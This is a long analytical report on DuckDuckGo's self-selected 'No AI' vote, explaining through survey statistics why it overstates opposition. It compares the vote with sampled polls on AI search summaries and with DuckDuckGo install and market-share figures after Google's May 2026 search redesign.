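To prove the identity, let R be 1 for people who voted and 0 for everyone else, and let G be 1 for people who favour No and 0 for people who favour Yes. The No share in the count is the population average of R × G divided by f, the average of R. Subtracting the true No share, which is the average of G, leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. The covariance is the correlation between R and G multiplied by their standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives the middle term of the identity. The proof uses only algebra, so the formula holds exactly for any count, random or not.

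If the true split in the same population of 260 million is 50-50, the error is 0.4, or 40 points. The fraction who voted is 0.067%, which makes the middle term about 38.5, and σ is 0.5. The correlation must therefore be 0.4 / (38.5 × 0.5), or about 0.02.

Meng warns against dismissing a correlation of 0.02 as negligible, as researchers usually would, because the correlation cannot be large when few people take part. With this turnout and an evenly split population, its maximum would be 0.026, reached only if every vote were for No. A value of 0.02 is about four-fifths of that maximum. In a random sample from the same population, the correlation would typically be about 0.00006.

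Meng also converts such errors into an equivalent random sample, the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be just as inaccurate on average. In an evenly divided population, the typical error from n random respondents is 0.5 / √n. Setting this equal to 0.4, or 40 percentage points, gives an n of about 1.6. The 175,354 votes would then carry as much information about the population as fewer than two people picked at random. One random respondent gives a result of either 0% or 100%, which is always 50 points off, while two have a typical error of about 35 points, so an error of 40 points falls between them.

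The population of 260 million is an assumption, since people in any country could vote. The correlation would be about 0.06 if the population were the 30 million users DuckDuckGo claims in the United States, and about 0.005 if it were 5 billion people worldwide. The equivalent random sample would stay at 1.6, because it depends only on the size of the error and how divided people are.

The assumption of an even split matters far more. These are the results for 260 million people with other true shares:

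| True share for No | Ratio of voting rates (r) | Error of the vote | Correlation (ρ) | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | 60 points | 0.034 | less than 1 person |
| 50% | 9 | 40 points | 0.021 | 1.6 people |
| 75% | 3 | 15 points | 0.009 | 8 people |
| 85% | 1.6 | 5 points | 0.004 | 51 people |

Even in the last row, where the vote is quite close to the truth, a pollster could have been as accurate by questioning 51 people chosen at random. Nobody can tell from the votes which row is right. Meng explains that the data defect correlation cannot be calculated from the sample alone, since everyone in it took part. Calculating it requires an outside measurement of the same opinion.

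If ten times as many people had voted at the same relative rates, the result would still have been 90% to 10%, with the same error, but the calculated margin of error would have shrunk from 0.14 points to 0.04. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Random sampling avoids this problem, and Meng compares it to tasting well-stirred soup, where a spoonful is enough however big the pot is.

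### Large counts that went wrong

The best-known failure of a very large poll came in 1936. The Literary Digest, an American magazine, mailed cards to about ten million people, roughly a quarter of the country's voters, asking how they would vote for president. According to History Matters, a history education website, the magazine had correctly predicted the winner of the previous five elections. This time 2,376,523 people replied, with 1,293,669 choosing the Republican, Alf Landon, and 972,897 choosing President Franklin Roosevelt. On 31 October the Digest forecast that Landon would win with 57% of the popular vote. Three days later Roosevelt won by 61% to 37%.

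The Literary Digest's 1936 presidential poll counted 2.4 million cards. A random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points, but the Digest overstated Landon's share of the two-candidate vote by almost 20 points. If the error came from supporters of each candidate being counted at different rates, a Landon supporter was about 2.2 times as likely as a Roosevelt supporter to end up in the count. A random sample of about six people would typically have had an error as large as the Digest's.

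The evidence in *President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* indicates that the Digest's mailing list was good enough to predict the right winner, and that the forecast failed because most of Roosevelt's supporters did not send back their cards. Many people have blamed the list instead. The Digest took most of its names from vehicle registrations and telephone books, according to Runestone Academy's *Investigation 1.16*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. During the Depression, people with cars and telephones were better off than average and more likely to be Republican.

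George Gallup, then a newcomer to polling, questioned far fewer people that autumn. His final poll put Roosevelt at 54%, seven points too low, but correctly showed him winning.

The Digest chose who would receive a card, but DuckDuckGo had no control over who received a link to its vote. The two sides could therefore differ both in how likely they were to hear about the vote and in how likely they were to respond. A ratio of 2.2 between the two sides' participation rates was enough to make the Digest's forecast wrong. If the population were evenly split, the ratio would have to be four times as large to produce DuckDuckGo's result.

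Modern survey methods have not removed the problem. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, Nature, 2021) compared three American surveys that asked adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The researchers could check the answers against the doses recorded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency.

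| Survey | How it found people | Typical size | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | invitations to a random selection of active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | texts and emails to a random selection of households with contact details on file | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points too high |
| Axios–Ipsos | an online panel that Ipsos recruits by post from a national address list | 1,000 per survey | about 4 points too high |

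The smallest survey, run by Ipsos, was the most accurate. Its 95% margin included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds, while the Facebook survey's margins were too narrow to see on a graph and missed the CDC's figure. In April 2021, each week's 250,000 Facebook responses were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10. Ipsos had been more careful about whom it reached, and supplied tablets and internet access to panel members who had no internet at home.

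Part of the Facebook survey's error came from the education and race of its respondents. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and their share of the sample was nearly 20 points too low. Pollsters often correct such gaps by weighting, which gives more influence to answers from underrepresented groups. But the Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race, and its vaccination figure was still more than ten points too high in late May. The people who answered must have differed from others in the same groups, or the survey must have had some other fault.

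Both of the inaccurate surveys had invited people chosen at random, an advantage DuckDuckGo's vote lacked. They also asked about a fact that the CDC could check, whereas no agency keeps a record of what people think about AI in search.

Errors can be even larger. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* covers two surveys of vaccination in India in 2021. The larger one, with a median of 25,000 respondents, was wrong by 37 percentage points on average, while the other, a designed survey with a median of 2,700, was wrong by 14. An error of 40 points is therefore quite believable in a vote with no sampling.

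In *Big data, big problems* (2021), researchers who worked on the Facebook survey objected to part of the criticism. They agreed that large, biased datasets call for care, but argued that the data defect correlation also picks up errors unrelated to who took part and is a poor guide to whether a survey can track trends. Their defence of trends has some merit in general, but Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's error on vaccination grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, which would have distorted the trend as well.

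Meng states that his identity applies when the recorded answers can be trusted. The 40-point example for DuckDuckGo treats each vote as one person's true opinion, but voters read the vague question in different ways. Some of the gap between the vote and any other measure of opinion may therefore come from the wording, and a perfect random sample would not have removed that part.

A small bias can make a large political poll much less accurate. Meng estimated that a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election had a data defect correlation of only about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. He calculated that, with that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would be as accurate as answers from about 400 people chosen at random. Trump's actual share also tended to fall further outside the survey's margin of error in states with more voters.

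*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports that the pattern returned in 2024. In states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, chance could explain the survey's error for Trump. In states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, the error was more than 10 standard deviations, five times the usual limit, so the estimates there were less precise than the sample sizes suggested.

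### What pollsters advise

In its best practices, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022), the main professional body for pollsters in the United States, distinguishes surveys by how people get into them. For a probability sample, researchers select people at random from a list that covers all or almost all of the population, such as every home address. Surveys of volunteers from online panels, or of people recruited through social media, use nonprobability samples. DuckDuckGo's vote belongs in the nonprobability group.

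In its report on online panels, AAPOR calls it "misleading" to give a margin of sampling error for an opt-in or self-identified sample, and advises researchers against describing such samples as representative. The American pollster Gary Langer (2026) repeated both warnings at AAPOR's conference in May 2026, and added that in several studies opt-in samples had estimated population characteristics less accurately than probability samples.

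The association does allow pollsters to estimate the precision of nonprobability surveys in other ways. Its guidance (AAPOR, 2016) lists four common methods and encourages researchers to choose the one that best suits their design. One method produces a credibility interval, a range that depends on a statistical model of how the respondents relate to the population and can be wrong if the model is wrong. *Understanding a “credibility interval”* (AAPOR, 2012) urges caution with these intervals and stresses that they differ from the familiar margin of error.

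DuckDuckGo has little data to put into such a model. Companies that run opt-in panels usually know their members' age, sex and education. According to the *AAPOR Report on Online Panels*, researchers who use these panels generally accept that they have significant biases, and try to correct them by weighting or by choosing a balanced group of members. DuckDuckGo could weight its anonymous votes by country or state, but it does not know how voters' interest in AI differed from that of other people in the same place, which is the difference most likely to have affected the result.

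The polling company Gallup advises against using online opt-in samples for topics closely related to internet access, because people who are offline cannot take part. A vote about AI that spreads through technology forums has a similar weakness, because its subject also affects who sees it.

DuckDuckGo's closing page did not include a margin of error, which is in keeping with AAPOR's advice.

### What the vote does establish

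The published 90% is rounded, so No received between about 157,000 and 158,700 votes in eleven days. The number of people who voted No may be lower, because some may have voted more than once.

The speed of the voting is more revealing than the total. Almost 50,000 votes came in over a long weekend, before DuckDuckGo had promoted the vote. About 93% of them were No, so opponents of AI cast around 46,000 votes in those days.

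The result shows that many opponents of AI were ready to act and could reach one another quickly. In any population where fewer than 90% favour No, opponents also voted at a higher rate than supporters. But voting took one click and committed nobody to changing a setting or leaving a search engine, so the result gives little idea of how strongly the voters felt.

The vote also drew only a small share of DuckDuckGo's users. The company claims more than 100 million worldwide, so even if every vote came from a different user, fewer than 0.2% took part. But a company can offer a search page without AI whatever share of the public wants one, and tens of thousands of votes in a weekend were useful evidence of demand for such a page.

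## What sampled surveys found in 2025 and 2026

In sampled surveys, far fewer than 90% of people opposed AI answers. In the closest match to DuckDuckGo's vote, Verasight's *What people want from AI search summaries*, 22% of US adults said they would turn AI answers off for all their Google searches if they could, and another 28% would turn them off for some. Most Americans now see AI answers, and most of those who have seen them find them at least somewhat useful. But none of the pollsters offered a plain choice between Yes AI and No AI, and their results vary widely with the question asked.

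### How many people see and read AI answers

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 US adults from 18 to 24 August 2025 for *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. Pew recruits its panel by picking home addresses at random. In the survey, 65% said they saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, including 45% who saw them often or extremely often. Another 17% said they rarely or never saw them, and 13% were not sure.

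Pew repeated the survey a year later, from 24 to 30 August 2026. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reported that 77% now saw AI summaries at least sometimes. The share who saw them often had risen to 59%, according to *Tuesday, December 8, 2026* (2026), an issue of Plainspoke's newsletter about AI. Among adults under 30, 76% saw them often, compared with 33% of those aged 65 and over.

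Figures from other countries are similar where Google offers the feature. *Generative AI and news report 2025*, from the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, is based on a YouGov survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. On average, 54% said they had seen an AI answer to one of their searches in the past week. The share was 70% in Argentina, 64% in Britain and 61% in the United States, but only 29% in France, where Google had not yet launched AI Overviews. The low French figure suggests that people can report roughly whether they see AI answers, though 19% across the six countries did not know.

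From 17 to 23 February 2026, three weeks after DuckDuckGo's vote closed, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults whether they ever read the AI summaries that appear above search results. 60% said yes, 30% said no and 10% were not sure, with a margin of error of 1.6 points (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). The 30% who said no include both people who dislike AI answers and people who had never noticed one.

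Asking whether people ever read AI summaries counts even those who rarely do. When YouGov surveyed 1,167 US adults on 27 February 2025, 38% said they read the summaries in at least half of their searches, while 36% said they skipped them and went straight to the ordinary results. Morning Consult's *Americans Can’t Look Away From AI Summaries* (2025) reports that 58% of 2,208 US adults referred to AI summaries in a typical search that May. More than half of that group, 31% of all adults, consulted the summary about as often as they scrolled down to the results. Only 10% relied on the summary alone.

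These surveys differ in quality as well as wording. YouGov selects its respondents from an opt-in panel and weights them to match the population. Pew recruits its respondents at random, so its figures are safer to rely on where the two disagree.

### Whether people find AI answers useful

Pew called Americans "lukewarm" about AI summaries in 2025, while Morning Consult wrote in a heading that the summaries had "won over the public", but the two organizations had found much the same thing. In Pew's survey, 20% of people who had seen AI summaries called them extremely or very useful, 52% somewhat useful, and 28% not too useful or not at all useful. Pew emphasized the 20%. Morning Consult asked about seven common kinds of search and combined "very" with "somewhat" helpful, which gave about two-thirds. Combining Pew's "extremely", "very" and "somewhat" useful responses gives 72%.

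YouGov's figure from February 2025 was lower than Pew's, with 52% finding the summaries at least somewhat helpful. Pew asked only people who had seen AI summaries, which may explain some of the gap, since people who have never noticed the summaries are unlikely to call them helpful.

Opinion of AI answers improved slightly as they became more common. Plainspoke reported that by August 2026, 25% of those who had seen them called them extremely or very useful, up from 20%, and the share who found them of little or no use had fallen from 28% to 24%. DuckDuckGo held its vote about halfway between Pew's two surveys, so the vote did not coincide with a lasting fall in public approval.

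Younger people and men viewed AI summaries most favourably in YouGov's survey. Among Gen Z (born from 1997 to 2012), 74% considered the summaries useful, compared with 31% of baby boomers. Among young men in cities, 51% wanted AI summaries to be the default, compared with 21% of all adults. The programmers who found DuckDuckGo's vote early through Hacker News were probably younger than average and mostly men, yet the early count was 96% for No AI. If so, weighting the votes by age and sex would have done little to correct the result and could have increased the lead for No AI.

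### How much people trust them

Results vary even more on questions about trust. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April how much they trusted AI to "provide accurate information". 47% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, 45% not much or not at all, and 8% were not sure. Only 23% trusted AI to make ethical decisions.

YouGov's *How is AI changing the way people search for information?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 US adults about online search and calls trust the biggest barrier to wider use of AI assistants, YouGov's term for tools such as ChatGPT. According to Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search*, 28% of Americans who search online trusted information from an AI assistant, while 70% trusted a search engine. The headline is misleading if "AI search" includes Google's AI Overviews. These appear within a search engine, so people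 who read them could reasonably have counted them under either answer.

The figure was even lower in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey. Press Gazette, a British news site about journalism, reported that a fifth of people across the countries surveyed trusted answers from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted news in general. In Britain, only 6% trusted the chatbots' answers. The survey was about news, a subject on which people are more cautious, and many respondents had never used a chatbot for it.

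| What the pollster asked about | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information in AI summaries, August 2025 (Pew Research Center) | US adults who had seen them | 53% had at least some trust, including 6% who had a lot |
| The same, August 2026 (Plainspoke, reporting Pew) | US adults who had seen them | 58% had at least some trust |
| AI answers in search, June–July 2025 (Reuters Institute) | people in six countries who had seen one in the past week | 50% trusted them |
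| AI's ability to provide accurate information, spring 2026 (YouGov) | US adult citizens | 47% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount |
| AI summaries compared with ordinary results, February 2025 (YouGov) | US adults | about 20% trusted the summaries more, 33% less |
| Information from AI assistants, 2026 (Search Engine Journal, reporting YouGov) | US adults who search online | 28% trusted it |

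The same question in Pew's 2025 survey could be quoted to show that Americans distrust AI answers (6%) or that they trust them (53%). The answer options also matter. Almost all of Pew's respondents fell into two groups, 53% with some trust and 46% with little or none. The Reuters Institute offered a neutral option, "neither trust nor distrust", and between a quarter and a third of people chose it.

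Many people use AI answers without trusting them. In Pew's 2025 survey, 72% of those who had seen AI summaries found them at least somewhat useful, and 46% had little or no trust in them. These figures add up to 118%, so at least about 18% of the group gave both answers. Someone could reasonably give both if they treat the summary as a hint about which link to open.

The Reuters Institute found that people who trusted AI answers were more likely to say they checked the sources. Of those who trusted the answers, 46% said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. People who distrust the answers may ignore both the answers and the links. The researchers also suggested that clicking might build trust, because readers see that the answer matches the page.

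### Who would turn AI answers off

Verasight, an American polling company, questioned 1,509 US adults from 30 July to 4 August 2025. It finds its panel members through random postal addresses, random text messages and targeted online recruitment, so its sample is only partly random. It began one question with "If Google let you turn AI summaries off, would you…" and offered four answers:

- Keep them on for all searches: 25%
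- Turn them off for some searches: 28%
- Turn them off for all searches: 22%
- Not sure: 25%

DuckDuckGo's vote did not offer the survey's most popular answer. A quarter of people were undecided, even though 44% of respondents said they had seen an AI summary on every or almost every search in the past week. The question's opening words reminded people that Google did not offer a switch, which may have encouraged some to want one. Unlike DuckDuckGo's vote, though, the question described a specific choice about search.

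Press Gazette reported similar results from another US survey in 2025. Given the option, 17.7% of respondents would turn AI Overviews off for all queries and 38% would do so for some. Yet 66% were very or somewhat satisfied with them, and fewer than 9% were dissatisfied. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% were satisfied with the feature but would still turn it off for at least some queries. A reporter could truthfully write a headline that two-thirds of Americans like AI Overviews or that most would turn them off.

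When YouGov asked in February 2025 whether AI summaries should be the default way for search engines to present results, 21% agreed. The other 79% will have included people who preferred an optional summary, or one that appears beside the links without replacing them, and people with no opinion, so 79% is not the share who wanted no AI answers.

People are less likely to have changed a setting than to say they would. On DuckDuckGo's podcast in March 2026, Pappis said that in the company's polling of US adults, about 13% were actively disabling AI features in search or in their browser. He did not give the sample size, the dates or the question. The figure is lower than Verasight's 22%, but the two are compatible because some people who object to a feature never look for the switch, and Google offered no switch for AI Overviews. The 13% also includes people who had turned off an AI feature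 in a browser but kept AI answers in search.

Pappis contrasted the 13% with a December 2025 survey in which 54% of US adults had avoided AI-powered features. The podcast's transcript gives the survey's source as "Resilience [CHECK]", a sign that whoever prepared it was unsure of the name. The source is probably Relyance AI, which has a similar-sounding name and sells software for tracking personal data through AI systems. Relyance AI (2025) announced a survey of 1,017 US consumers that same month, conducted by the research company TrueDot.ai. Pappis also said that people in the research wanted "data traceability", which is what Relyance sells. But the identification is only probable, because the 54% appears in neither the press release nor the company's online summary, *The AI Data Ultimatum*.

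If the figure is Relyance's, it comes from a company that profits from worry about AI and data. The rest of the survey shows how much its wording could affect the results. When asked whether they would switch to a competitor that was open about its use of data in AI, even at higher prices, 76% of respondents said they were likely to. Only 50% chose openness when asked to pick between the brand that shows where their data goes and the brand with the lowest price, which made the price harder to ignore.

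"Avoided" is also much broader than "disabled". A person can avoid an AI feature by scrolling past it, declining a pop-up or never opening a chatbot. The same group of adults could easily produce 54% for "avoided" and 13% for "disabled".

Two other surveys covered control over AI features generally. According to EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns*, 31% of US adults told YouGov they would drop a product entirely if they could not turn off its AI assistant. They were answering about a hypothetical product, and Google is harder to give up than most products. In a survey by the software company Shift, reported by PPC Land, 51% said it was important to be able to customize or limit AI features, and 26% had difficulty managing them or turning them off. Shift has its own products to sell, but the majority is easy to believe given Verasight's results and how modest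 the demand is.

### Why people object

The objection with the most evidence is that AI makes errors. A third of adults in YouGov's February 2025 survey considered AI summaries less trustworthy than ordinary results. In the survey reported by Press Gazette, respondents classed half the errors they had encountered as inaccuracies, about a fifth as outdated answers and another fifth as irrelevant to the query. People worry more when a mistake could hurt them. In YouGov's (2026) survey of 1,082 US adult citizens from 1 to 5 April, 20% had not used AI to look up the answer to a question and would not consider doing so, while 42% said the same of health advice.

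Privacy is another common concern, though most of the figures are about AI in general or about chatbots. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 71% expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3% expected it to become more secure. Pew also asked 2,502 adults who did not use chatbots why they stayed away. The major reasons were:

| Major reason for not using AI chatbots | Share of non-users |
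|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% |
| Do not trust them to give accurate information | 45% |
| Do not know how to use them | 29% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% |

An AI answer on a results page raises a somewhat different privacy question from a chatbot, because the person has already sent the query to the search engine before the answer appears, and people tend to tell a chatbot more. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), based on a survey of nearly 2,000 US adults, reports that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people they trusted. It also reports that 58% of respondents were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations to train AI. DuckDuckGo sells private chat as a remedy, and it asked people about six little-known ways chats can be stored or disclosed.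 If the question about training came after that list, the list probably increased the discomfort.

Lack of interest was the most common reason Pew's non-users gave, ahead of privacy and accuracy. PC Gamer reported a similar finding from the market research company Circana, in which a third of consumers did not want AI on their devices, saying they did not need it. Improving the technology may therefore not win these people over. In YouGov's study of online search, 49% of people who did not use AI to search said that none of the suggested improvements, such as clear links to sources, would increase their trust in an AI answer.

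Harm to publishers is a prominent topic in public arguments about AI answers, because a reader who stops at the summary may never visit the website that supplied the information. When Verasight asked people whether they were concerned that AI search results might reduce traffic to the original websites, 53% had not thought much about it, 24% were concerned and 23% were not.

There is less evidence on the complaint that AI answers push links down the page. The 36% who told YouGov they skipped the summary have a practical reason to resent the space it takes up, but YouGov did not establish how many of them resented it, and some may not mind scrolling past.

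Some people object to AI as a whole. Pew found in February 2026 that 40% of US adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive effect and 31% expected it to be equally positive and negative. Pew also found that 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. In YouGov's spring survey, people could choose several words to describe how they felt about advances in AI. The most common were "cautious", at 54%, and "concerned", at 47%, while 16% chose "excited".

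AI use is widespread despite these worries. In the same Pew survey, 49% of adults used AI chatbots, and 42% used them to search for information. In Britain, King's College London found that more than 40% of people were limiting their use of AI. Kate Devlin, one of the researchers, argued that people need to be able to choose when AI is applied and to opt out where it matters, a position close to DuckDuckGo's.

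### Why people approve

Speed and convenience were the main reasons people gave the Reuters Institute for trusting AI answers. The researchers asked people to explain in their own words and did not publish a percentage for each reason. One person wrote that an AI answer was fast, saved time and was usually close to what they were looking for. Others thought AI "knows" more because it combines information from a vast number of sources.

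The researchers compared this to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting something good enough without searching for the best. Satisficing suits quick factual questions, where a slightly imperfect answer does little harm. Many respondents said they checked answers about health or politics elsewhere. The 28% in Verasight's survey who would turn AI answers off for some searches may think the same way, though Verasight did not ask which searches.

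People give similar reasons for using chatbots to follow the news. GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists, reported that users in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey valued chatbots' speed, their summaries of complicated stories, and the chance to ask follow-up questions or get a translation. Only 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, so these views come from a small group.

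The Reuters Institute also found in 2025 that more people expected AI to improve their experience of search engines than to worsen it. Their expectations were more positive for search than for news media, government or politicians. People can therefore welcome AI in search while fearing its effect elsewhere.

### Comparing the surveys with the 90%

Verasight's survey can serve as a rough outside check on the vote if its four answers are reduced to two. Among respondents who would always keep AI answers on or always turn them off, 47% would turn them off. That is close to the even split Weinberg reported among DuckDuckGo's users, although Verasight surveyed a different population about a different search engine.

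It is less clear how the people in Verasight's survey who would turn AI answers off for some searches would have voted. If all of them had voted Yes and the undecided had stayed away, No would have received 29% of the vote. If all of them had voted No instead, it would have received 67%. If the undecided had voted No as well, it would have received 75%, which is the highest share possible from these answers and 15 points below the actual result of 90%.

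For Verasight's results to produce a 90% majority for No, leaving out the undecided, people on the No side would have to have been about 4 to 22 times as likely to vote as people on the Yes side. The range is wide because it depends on how people who want AI answers some of the time would vote on a ballot with no option for them.

This comparison assumes that voters were thinking about search, but DuckDuckGo's question did not mention it. Pew's February 2026 survey suggests that many may have been thinking of something else. When Pew asked adults for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and only 3% named search engines.

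If voters took the question to be about AI in general, the public was closer to their position. Among adults who told Pew that AI's effect on society would be mainly positive or mainly negative, 71% said negative. The equivalent figure in YouGov's spring survey was 60%. Both figures are well below 90%, and people can expect harm from AI without wanting to do without it. On this reading, pessimists would need to have been about 4 to 6 times as likely to vote as optimists for the result to reach 90%.

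| Result | Who answered | Is it fair to compare it with the vote? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% voted No AI | anyone who chose to vote, January 2026 | |
| 22% would turn AI answers off for all Google searches, and 28% for some (Verasight) | 1,509 US adults, summer 2025 | Yes, if the vote is read as being about search. This is the closest match, but people had four answers to choose from. |
| 40% expected AI to affect society negatively, and 16% positively (Pew Research Center) | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Partly, if the vote is read as being about AI in general. It measures expectations, not a wish to avoid AI. |
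| 21% wanted AI summaries to be the default (YouGov) | 1,167 US adults, February 2025 | Only with care. The other 79% include people who want AI answers to be optional. |
| about 13% had disabled AI features in search or browser (DuckDuckGo) | US adults, number not published | No. It measures an action, and many people had no switch to use. |
| 60% read AI summaries (Pew Research Center) | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | No. People read summaries they would prefer not to have. |
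| 58% had at least some trust in AI summaries (Plainspoke, reporting Pew) | US adults who had seen them, August 2026 | No. Some people who distrust AI answers still find them useful. |

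## What people did after Google's redesign of May 2026

In May 2026 Google built more AI into its search box, giving people who disliked AI in search another reason to leave. DuckDuckGo reported a rise in new installs, but it was small compared with Google's audience, and there is no sign of it in DuckDuckGo's share of US search over the following months. Google's figures for AI Mode use were much bigger, though people can use a feature without preferring it. The best evidence on preference comes from an experiment that hid AI Overviews from some Google users for two weeks. Hardly any of them were sure that something had changed, and they were as satisfied with Google as the people who still saw the AI answers.

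### What Google changed on 19 May

Google announced the redesign at I/O, its annual conference for developers. Google's *A new era for AI Search* calls it the biggest upgrade to the search box in over 25 years. The new box looks much like the old one-line box (Michigan Public, 2026), but it grows with the query, and people can add pictures, videos, files or open browser tabs. As they type, AI suggests ways to word the question, going further than the old autocomplete. 9to5Google's *Google gets ‘intelligent’ Search box redesign* (2026) also lists new shortcuts under the box, including one to AI Mode.

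Google also connected AI Overviews to AI Mode. People could now ask a follow-up question to an AI Overview on the same page and continue the search as a conversation in AI Mode. The change went live worldwide on the day Google announced it. Before then, people had mostly reached AI Mode by choosing its tab.

Google did not make AI Mode the default, and an ordinary query still returned a range of results. Marie Haynes, a search consultant quoted by PPC Land (2026), said many in her trade had feared that AI Mode would become the default, and added, "boy are we getting close to that". Google did not announce a way to turn off AI Overviews.

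Much of what Google showed at I/O was not yet available. Agents that watch the web for new information and small custom tools that Search builds on request were due in the summer or later, in some cases only for paying subscribers. People who left Google in the last week of May were therefore reacting to the new box, the link to AI Mode, or the news coverage.

### DuckDuckGo's installs and visits

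About a week after the announcement, DuckDuckGo gave several news outlets figures for 20 to 25 May. It had compared them with figures for the previous six days, according to CyberInsider (2026). Engadget's *DuckDuckGo reports a surge in installs* (2026) and other reports included the same figures, and the company supplied later figures over the next few days.

| What DuckDuckGo counted | Dates | Average rise | Highest day |
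|---|---|---|---|
| US installs | 20–25 May | 18.1% | 30.5%, on 25 May |
| US installs on iOS, Apple's mobile system | 20–25 May | 33% | 69.9%, on 25 May |
| Visits to the No AI page | 20–25 May | 22.7% | 27.7%, on 24 May |
| US installs, later figure | 20–26 May | 21% | not given |
| Visits to the No AI page, later figure | from 19 May to about 28 May | about 84% | more than three times the usual level, on 28 May |

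Installs were highest on Memorial Day. DuckDuckGo said that activity usually falls over that weekend, so the holiday is unlikely to explain the rise. Installs were probably still climbing afterwards. Tom's Guide reported a later average increase of 21%, and if that average included only one extra day, 26 May, installs that day would have to have been up by 35% to 42%.

Visits to the No AI page were up by less than a quarter in the first six days, but the average increase had reached 84% a few days later. Both figures can be right if almost all the growth came after 25 May, with visits at about three times the usual level for the last few days. By then news sites had reported DuckDuckGo's first figures and told their readers about the page, so some of the later visitors may have been reacting to stories about people leaving Google.

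DuckDuckGo was also promoting new browser extensions that make No AI search the default in Chrome and Firefox, according to MacRumors' *DuckDuckGo's 'No AI' Search Traffic Climbs as Users Reject Google's AI Overhaul* (2026). A person who installs one may open the No AI page with every search, perhaps dozens of times a day. If the company counts each search as a visit, visits could triple with a much smaller increase in the number of people using the page.

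DuckDuckGo attributed the rise to Google. Tom's Guide's *'Google is force-feeding AI with no way to opt'* (2026) quoted the company as saying that "US growth ran multiples of the international rate", which it said pointed to a reaction to Google's "US-centric" announcement. The timing supports this explanation. The geographic argument is weaker because Google was releasing the new box wherever AI Mode was available, as Engadget pointed out. US growth may have been faster because news coverage was heavier there or because Americans were readier to switch.

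Estimates by the analytics company Apptopia also show average daily downloads of DuckDuckGo's app rising faster in the United States (29%) than worldwide (12%), according to Gadget Review's *DuckDuckGo Installs Surge 30% as Users Reject Google’s AI Search*. Apptopia's US figure is well above DuckDuckGo's own 18.1%, so DuckDuckGo does not seem to have exaggerated. The figures may differ because they cover different dates or because Apptopia estimates downloads and DuckDuckGo can count them.

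### How many people moved

An 18.1% rise in installs means that about 118 people installed the app for every 100 who would have in a normal week. It does not mean that DuckDuckGo's total number of users grew by 18.1%. DuckDuckGo did not give the baseline number of installs with its percentages, so they don't show how many more people installed the app.

DuckDuckGo advertises 9 million downloads a month on its website, or about 300,000 a day worldwide, which allows a rough estimate of the extra US installs. If Apptopia's growth rates of 29% in the United States and 12% overall are right, and downloads did not fall elsewhere, the US share was at most 41%. An 18.1% rise over six days would then mean at most about 135,000 extra installs, and a 29% rise at most about 215,000. Both are below 1% of the 30 million US users the company claims.

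The same problem is worse for the No AI page, because DuckDuckGo has not published visit counts for it. Tripling the page's traffic would add 20,000 visits a day if it usually had 10,000, or two million if it usually had a million. Even two million is small beside the roughly 100 million searches DuckDuckGo handles each day.

An install also shows only that somebody tried the app. One commenter on the MacRumors article had used DuckDuckGo a year before, gone back to Google because they found its results better, and now planned to try DuckDuckGo again. Another expected the new users to "come crawling back". Market share is a better measure of whether people stayed.

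StatCounter, a web analytics company, estimates those shares from the visits that search engines send to websites carrying its code. In February 2026, three months before the redesign, it estimated that DuckDuckGo had 1.84% of US search and Google had 84.17%, according to the marketing firm WebFX (2026). StatCounter's data for January to September 2026 showed averages of 1.73% for DuckDuckGo and 85.39% for Google, according to another marketing firm, MPG ONE (2026).

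The nine-month average of 1.73% could hide a brief spike in May and June or a small rise that lasted, but probably not a large rise that lasted. If DuckDuckGo's share had been a fifth above its February level of 1.84% from June to September, it would have to have averaged only about 1.35% from January to May, which is unlikely given the February figure.

StatCounter counts visits to websites, so any clicks lost to AI answers should also have lowered Google's measured share after the redesign. But Google's average for the nine months was higher than its February share. Very few Americans seem to have left Google over the new search box.

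### Google's usage figures

Google announced on 19 May that AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users a year after its debut, and that queries in AI Mode had more than doubled every quarter. It also said that total searches had reached a record in the previous quarter, and attributed this to people realising how much more Search could do for them. PC Gamer's *DuckDuckGo's AI-free search saw nearly 28% more visits* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that "People love" AI Mode, and reports that Google's search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026.

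All these results predate the redesign, so they cannot show how people received it. Doubling every quarter for a year means AI Mode grew at least sixteenfold, but Google did not give the starting number. DuckDuckGo's percentages have the same flaw.

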